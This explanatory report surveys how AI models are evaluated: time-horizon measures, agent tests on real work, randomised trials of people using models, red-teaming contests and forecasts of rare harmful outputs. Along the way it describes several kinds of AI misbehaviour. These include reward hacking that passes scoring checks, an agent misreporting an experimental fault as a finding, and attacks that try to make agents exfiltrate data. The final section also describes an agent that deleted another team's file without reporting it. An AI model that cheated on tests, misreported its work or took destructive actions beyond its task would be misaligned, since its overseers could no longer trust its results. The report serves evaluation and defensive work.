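| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% | METR |
| Taking people's failed attempts into account | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
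| A consistent error as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because the doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is 2.3 times longer and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would be underestimating the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

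All three analyses use METR's own tasks, so they can reveal mistakes in the calculation but can't show whether another set of tasks would give the same trend. METR's two versions agree, but they share 155 tasks and so are not independent replications, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). A separate METR study of nine other benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, provides better evidence. It found generally similar rates of growth but very different horizons.

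METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an unclear goal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a useful scale at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which this time predicted AI success poorly.

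Despite these criticisms, the evidence still supports rapid exponential growth in the horizon on well-specified software tasks. The exact horizon of a strong model is unreliable, and a 50% difference between two models near the top of the range is too small to rank them. The horizon also can't be used to estimate how much of an accountant's or a designer's work an agent could finish.

### Agents on a company's own work

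Some AI companies now track how well agents do on tasks from the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this for coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model.

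If success falls with length as it does on METR's tasks, a rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours. Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours on METR's tasks nine months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Others have used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate METR horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam finds these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

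Part of that gap probably reflects messier work. But the estimates extend METR's scale well beyond 16 hours, the longest horizon at which METR trusts it, and the companies may define or time tasks differently from METR. The comparison is good evidence against using extrapolated horizons to predict success in a real research group. It doesn't show how much of the 33-fold difference comes from the messier work and how much from the extrapolation.

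Epoch AI took a more direct approach and tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the result against a rubric that lists what it would require of an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be comfortable handing the task over to the model.

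In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models came up with promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Every result would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. A report that meets 13 of 20 requirements can still have the wrong conclusion, so someone has to check the conclusion before using the rest of the report.

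Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, grading the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

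The 17-point gap is a reason not to choose a model by its overall benchmark score, but other employers may not find the same gap. Epoch's tasks are few and reflect the needs of one small research organisation, and hand grading depends on the graders' taste. An agent that designs charts badly by Epoch's standards might suit a company with a different style.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If tasks are removed once models master them, models will always fall short on the ones that remain, so a shrinking set of tasks would be a sign of progress that the average score misses.

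The faults Epoch found resemble those METR saw in Mythos 5. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but produced one so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. An automatic check of code would rarely catch such failures to decide what matters.

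### Reading the transcripts

To find out why an agent failed, testers read its transcript, which records what it wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. Hong and colleagues found that it had set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

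A grader who read only Astra's report could have believed the surprising result or marked the report down for it. The record of the runs shows two separate mistakes. Astra set the limit too low, which a quick trial with a few questions would have exposed, and it didn't ask why so many answers were missing. Raising the limit would fix this experiment, but an agent that doesn't question missing answers will misread the next broken experiment too.

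Transcripts can also show that a success is false. An agent may pass by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any cheating that gets past these checks counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

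It is harder to tell from final results at what point in a task an agent goes wrong. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that using the measured curve's departure from this pattern to infer whether agents become more or less error-prone as they go on requires the assumption that the early part of a long task is comparable to a short task. A 16-hour task may start with a difficult design decision that one-hour tasks don't contain. Recording where each run first goes wrong avoids the assumption, but somebody has to read the runs.

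Transcripts of long tasks are long, and a test with 228 tasks and six attempts at each produces more than 1,300 of them, so testers increasingly have models read them. These models can misjudge what they read. In its pilot experiment, Astra was in effect reading other models' results and mistook a fault in its own set-up for a lack of ability. Bias is another danger, since Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that grades transcripts from its own family may therefore overlook weaknesses it shares.

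A model reader can still save most of the work if people check a random sample of its labels, including those for runs where it found no fault. Suppose it sorts 500 failed runs by cause, and people read 50 of them and disagree with 10 of its labels. Then about 20% of all its labels are probably wrong, give or take 11 points. The labels are accurate enough to identify a fault behind half the failures, but not to tell whether a new version has reduced a fault from 12% of failures to 8%.

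## Studies of people using the models

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and marks the answer. Someone using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, may leave out something important, and then has to decide whether to believe the reply. A person with a model can therefore fail at tasks the model can do alone, but can also succeed where the model fails by noticing its mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone answers 50. If the person follows the model's advice 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, they will get about 74 right. Someone who always follows the advice gets 90. Someone who follows all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice gets about 95. People do better than the model only if they reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

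Researchers use randomised trials to measure how a model affects people's work. They choose at random who may use the model, so the people with and without it have similar skill and motivation on average, and a difference in their results is probably due to the model. Many researchers call this effect "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

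### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The model was GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the results are now dated.

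About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a scale from 1 to 10, graders gave an average of 4.4 to work done without AI, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4, and 5.9 when the consultants using GPT-4 had also had the introduction.

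The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. If GPT-4 always recommended a wrong brand, it misled about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, and nearly three in ten of such consultants in the group with the introduction. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

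The wrong recommendations were also well argued. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation on how coherent and persuasive it was. They gave higher scores to people who had used GPT-4, even among those who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the reports by their arguments would have missed many of the errors.

The experiment shows that a model can make skilled people worse at their work. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail and tested only one such task. A newer model might well solve the same case.

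### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Randomizing tasks instead of people let the researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

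Tasks took 19% longer on average when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged only how AI would affect those times. One likely reason is that a developer does each task once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

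Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on tasks they already knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may have saved a lot of time even when the study was done.

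#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools that included coding agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
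| 47 new ones | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both ranges include no effect. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

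Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they had to do them by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

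These problems probably make the measured saving too small, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says recent models speed developers up. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. METR bases its view partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial found that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

#### Comparing two models

A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

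Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI or could hold back tasks. But the pilot compared one model with another, so it can't show how much either saves over using no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind models tend to do best on.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared models working alone with people using the same models. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

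| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than those who used their own sources. The models had enough medical knowledge, but people often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The researchers also had another language model play the patient, but this did not predict the failures of real people. Companies that test their chatbots on simulated patients may therefore overestimate how well the chatbots will work.

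The participants were imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too worried to read the answer carefully. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help when people leave out symptoms, but only another trial with people could show how much.

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of how people treated chatbots' health advice outside a trial. Of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

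### Biology novices at a desk and in a laboratory

Two studies of whether models help beginners with biology reached very different results, though both used models from around mid-2025. The question matters because the same skills could help someone produce a dangerous virus.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave written and programming tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. The researchers estimate that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The largest gain they highlight on a single benchmark was about fourfold, so the typical gain was probably smaller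 than the 4.16 estimate suggests.

On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, the novices with models did better than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, even though a novice could have matched a good model by copying its answers. As in the medical study, people did not get everything they could from the models.

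Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, the novices worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

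The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

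Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned analysis.

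Records of participants' actions help explain why the results of this trial differed from those of the written one. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never showed them a picture of their work.

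The people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped. Better training might have helped, since participants received only four hours. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

### How people guess what a model can do

Most people decide what to use a model for after trying it on a few questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from those questions to others. Survey participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected about 19,000 such cases, with questions from 79 kinds of task.

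For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could partly predict. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one (46% vs 32%). In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

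It is sensible to expect a person who answers one question correctly to answer similar ones correctly, but the same expectation can mislead when a model's abilities are uneven. Llama 2, a model from 2023, worked out which position a footballer was playing after players had swapped places, then failed an almost identical question. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

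Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who understands A's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. Someone who sees B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If their questions are split evenly between arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though B can do everything A can.

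The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations would match the actual results of eight models. GPT-4 did best for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who would rely on it only when at least 99% sure. At that 99% threshold, though, all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each was based on only 500 pairs of questions. The expectations were also the small language model's predictions, because nobody had asked people about these eight models by name.

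The ranking is therefore weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious people more. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, so the scores are better evidence that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

### Whether practice improves the guesses

People might learn a model's limits by using it for longer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and facts, each with two possible answers, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the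 right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each one, the students learned the right answer.

In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student's original answer. Students switched to the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Students followed the advisor less often when it had misled them before, but most still followed it after it had done so four times in a row. They had been unsure about the fifth question, so about 40% might have switched by chance.

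In the second experiment, students were not told the right answers, and the advisor's record made no difference to how often they followed it. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback sided with helpful models 67% of the time and with unhelpful ones 21%. People without feedback sided with helpful models 38% of the time and with unhelpful ones 48%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, at least partly because some later experiments ended with a question that people felt sure about.

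People mostly started out trusting the model and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they followed the model 83% of the time and a human advisor 65%. In the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive on the last question when it argued for a wrong answer (82%) as when it argued for a right one (76%).

GPT-4.5 was told to persuade, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. A model that makes an unintended mistake may express doubt or contradict itself, which would give people more signs that it was wrong. The conversations in the first experiment also lasted only 1.2 minutes on average, and the students had little to lose by being wrong. So the experiments probably overstate how easily an ordinary error misleads someone who cares about the answer. They still give good reason to think that people learn little from practice if they don't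 find out which answers were right.

Two other results support this. After many hours of working with AI, the developers in METR's first trial had lowered their estimate of the time it saved them only from 24% to 20%. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people tried to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its developer's instructions. Reading the chatbot's replies made their predictions slightly worse. A visual display of the activity inside the model improved them, especially when it covered the whole conversation. The study concerned behaviour, such as how a chatbot plays a role, so the display might not help people spot wrong facts.

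Users can create their own feedback by regularly asking a model work questions they already know the answers to. An accountant can do this easily with last year's books, but it is much harder for someone with an unfamiliar symptom, who most needs to know whether the answer is right.

### Why trials lag behind the models

Only studies like these show what real people ask, what they leave out and which answers they believe, but the studies take a long time. The consultants used a model from April 2023. The study's results came out as a working paper that September and in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. If the time horizons of software agents double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they roughly triple in that time.

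Trials also need many people to detect small effects. Suppose half of people succeed at a task without a model and 60% succeed with one. Researchers need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 80% succeed with the model, fewer than 40 per group are enough. Small trials can therefore miss effects that would matter across millions of users.

Larger trials with current models are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that measured how much an unreleased model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, compared with ordinary internet access. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, checked over 2,000 registrations by hand and ended up with 527 usable red teams. Few employers could run a trial of this size for each new version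 of a model.

An employer choosing between two models could copy METR's pilot on a smaller scale by randomly assigning staff to one model or the other and giving everyone the same task. Graders should not know which model each person used, and they should check the facts as well as the writing, because the consultants' wrong answers were also persuasive.

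## Red-teaming

Red-teamers look for failures, whereas benchmarks and trials mostly use tasks that represent ordinary work. A red-teamer may try anything, follow up whatever looks odd and drop whatever the system handles well.

A failure that testers can reproduce is real, even if it took them a thousand attempts to find. But users won't necessarily encounter it once in a thousand requests, because the testers' attempts weren't ordinary requests. Suppose one airline chatbot miscalculates refunds only for tickets bought on 29 February, and another gets one refund in fifty wrong. A good red team may find both errors within a day, and its reports on them could look much alike. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that there are none, since other testers might have found some by looking elsewhere.

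*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which used such a team to model the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security adopted the practice long before AI companies did. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described an early large exercise in which paid crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from language models. Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them.

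### How an exercise runs

Suppose an airline wants to test an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The team first writes down the agent's version, its tools, its existing safeguards and what counts as a failure, such as paying a refund that the rules forbid. Feffer and colleagues would also have the team state the acceptable level of risk in advance, which makes it harder to choose a threshold to fit the results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own exercises, favours imitating real attacks on the whole product. A wrong refund may come from the payment software, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

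The airline then chooses its testers and gives them roughly the time and tools a determined customer would have. The testers might guess that the agent stops following the rules when a customer keeps changing plans, try several versions of that conversation, and pursue the ones that go wrong.

After a failure, the team reruns the same conversation from a clean start. If the agent makes a wrong payment in 6 of 20 runs, its failure rate on that conversation is probably between 12% and 54%. The team should check what the agent did, because the agent's own description can mislead. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) examined 630 recorded runs in which attackers tried to make an agent send data out of a closed environment. For one family of attacks, a language model acting as judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model under attack. The environment had recorded no network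 commands, because the agents had only described or simulated the steps. The judge also erred in the other direction on another family of attacks, reporting no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 although the agent had run network commands in 30% of the runs.

Severity depends on how much harm one occurrence does, how easily someone could trigger it and whether anyone would notice. An $80 refund that the accounts department catches matters less than a single leak of another passenger's passport details, even if the refund error is far more common. The team then groups the failures, and can treat two as the same type if one fix would remove both.

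After the fix, the team repeats the conversations that failed and adds variants the developers haven't seen, because the agent may have learned to handle only the known examples. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same problem with the benchmarks companies use to test whether their models behave well, since it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. The team should also retest ordinary requests, because an agent that refuses every refund will pass a test for wrongful refunds.

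### Experts, crowds and automated search

The choice of testers affects which failures red-teaming finds. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, subject experts usually had more time than crowdworkers and could explore complicated risks, sometimes on versions of the model without safeguards. Crowdworkers had time limits, and some kept probing the same area because it was easy to get harmful output there, so harder areas may have gone untested.

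Contests can counter this by setting the targets. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute on 44 specified kinds of harmful behaviour by agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 testers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in a later contest, and every model failed at least once. The company relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

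Most people find nothing, even with prizes on offer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants for the contest of November 2026, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. If five participants were picked at random, there would be about a 22% chance that none of them had broken a model. The hardest model to break was broken on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

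Models can also do the searching. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune used one model as a "scientist" to invent tasks for another. When GPT-4o played both parts, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that counted as interestingly new. They fell into 25 clusters, in areas ranging from Sudoku to legal texts. This kind of search finds surprising successes as well as failures. But a model may not invent the tasks that would expose its own blind spots, which is a reason to pair different models, as the researchers also did.

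Automated marking has a similar weakness. Feffer and colleagues point out that programs for detecting offensive replies learn from existing collections of examples, which cover only some kinds of offence. A sensible division of labour is to let models try many variations while people choose the targets and examine unusual results. This division may change, though. A December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan found that purpose-built AI agents could outperform most human professionals in a live test of a company's computer security, at a fraction of the cost.

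### From a list of failures to a map

A user can't tell from a list of failures which untested tasks are risky. To generalise from the failures, FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, with a small weight for the tasks' content. Grouping by subject could separate tasks that the same models fail for the same reason, such as a history question and a coding task.

Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, including GSM8K, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models failed. A clustering program sorted these into 25 groups. To test the groups, Saban rebuilt them without one model, then tried to rank that model's weak areas from a few tasks.

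The ranking estimated from 50 tasks spread over the groups had a Kendall's τ of 0.81 with the true ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Fifty random tasks reached 0.34, or about 67% of pairs. The advantage depends heavily on the number of tasks. With 25 tasks, grouping was hardly better than random choice, and with 100 it did about as well as drawing evenly from each benchmark.

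Missing data are a more serious problem. Twelve of the models had no results for half the benchmarks, and 55% of the entries in the table were blank. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so some tasks may have been grouped together because they share these filled-in values.

Many of the recorded failures also look spurious. At least one of the four recent models failed 91% of the questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98% of the tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. These two benchmarks make up three quarters of the tasks on the map. In one group of business questions, GPT-5.4 failed 96%, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. A fault in the prompts or the marking is a likelier explanation than a gap in GPT-5.4's knowledge, so part of this map probably reflects faults in the test.

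The groups' labels are not very reliable either. When a second model checked an earlier version with 15 groups, its results matched the type of failure given for 11 of them, but it rated only 55% of the sampled tasks as fitting their group's label.

Saban's other results suggest that the approach is worth repeating with cleaner data. Saban predicted a new model's failures by copying those of the most similar model. This distinguished the new model's weak groups from its strong ones 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of all the models. The result fits Aijaz and colleagues' finding that models mostly lack the same facts. In a separate set of 363 conversations, all five models failed a group of 162, most of which were among the longest in the set. Only GPT-5.4 failed another group of 21, which Saban attributes to the testing software.

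### When to stop looking

Testers can use their own records to estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, the same idea that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (failures recorded)

If 30 of 200 recorded failures are each the only one of its type, the next failure has about a 15% chance of being of a new type. This is because a failure removed at random from the record and then found again would look new only if no others of its type were left, as is the case for 30 of the 200.

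The estimate is rough. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, the 95% margin would be about 7 points either way. It still helps testers plan. At 15%, they can expect a new type about once every seven failures. If 2.8% of their attempts cause a failure, as in Gray Swan's November contest, that is about one new type per 240 attempts. Whether another 240 attempts are worthwhile depends on how bad the missing failures could be, which the formula doesn't estimate.

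The formula assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same fixed mix. Red teams break this assumption because they adapt. If the team above finds an easy failure and records 200 more examples of it, the estimate falls from 15% to 7.5% (30 out of 400), although nobody has learned anything about the rest of the system. The crowdworkers who kept returning to easy areas would have made the estimate misleadingly low in the same way. A prize for new types makes the estimate too high, because testers stop recording repeats.

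One remedy is to set aside part of the effort for prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool, and to apply the formula only to the failures those prompts produce. The estimate then applies to that pool. The team also needs to decide how to group failures before counting them, because narrower categories produce more types of failure that appear only once.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

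Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day. A failure too rare to show up in testing can therefore happen often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict such failures from small tests.

For each query, they measure the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet given one. Sometimes they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer. Otherwise they ask the same question a hundred times or more. Then they fit a curve to the ten highest chances in the test. With Q(n) for the highest chance to expect among n queries,

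−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from testing and the others from the formula. The logarithm shrinks by a third at each step.

| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
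| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harm. Among 100,000 queries, there would probably be one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, and an attacker can keep trying it. Harm can also occur when no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

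Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests that another model had written about 19 dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

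Most of these forecasts concerned one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other wordings. A smaller test sampled answers repeatedly and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also forecast how often a developer's instructions to a model, such as a request to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose bad options, such as gaining power. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, and developers most need forecasts in these cases. The questions were multiple choice, and the same models might act differently when writing freely.

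The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests they were based on. Nobody has checked whether the curve holds over a millionfold step, such as from a thousand queries to a billion. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails. It is therefore better suited to accidental failures in steady use than to attacks. A company could keep updating the forecast with real queries after release.

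### A standard test for cheating

Once testers know about a kind of failure, they can build a benchmark for it by writing fixed scenarios and running every model through them, which lets people compare failure rates. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating, on ordinary tasks. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

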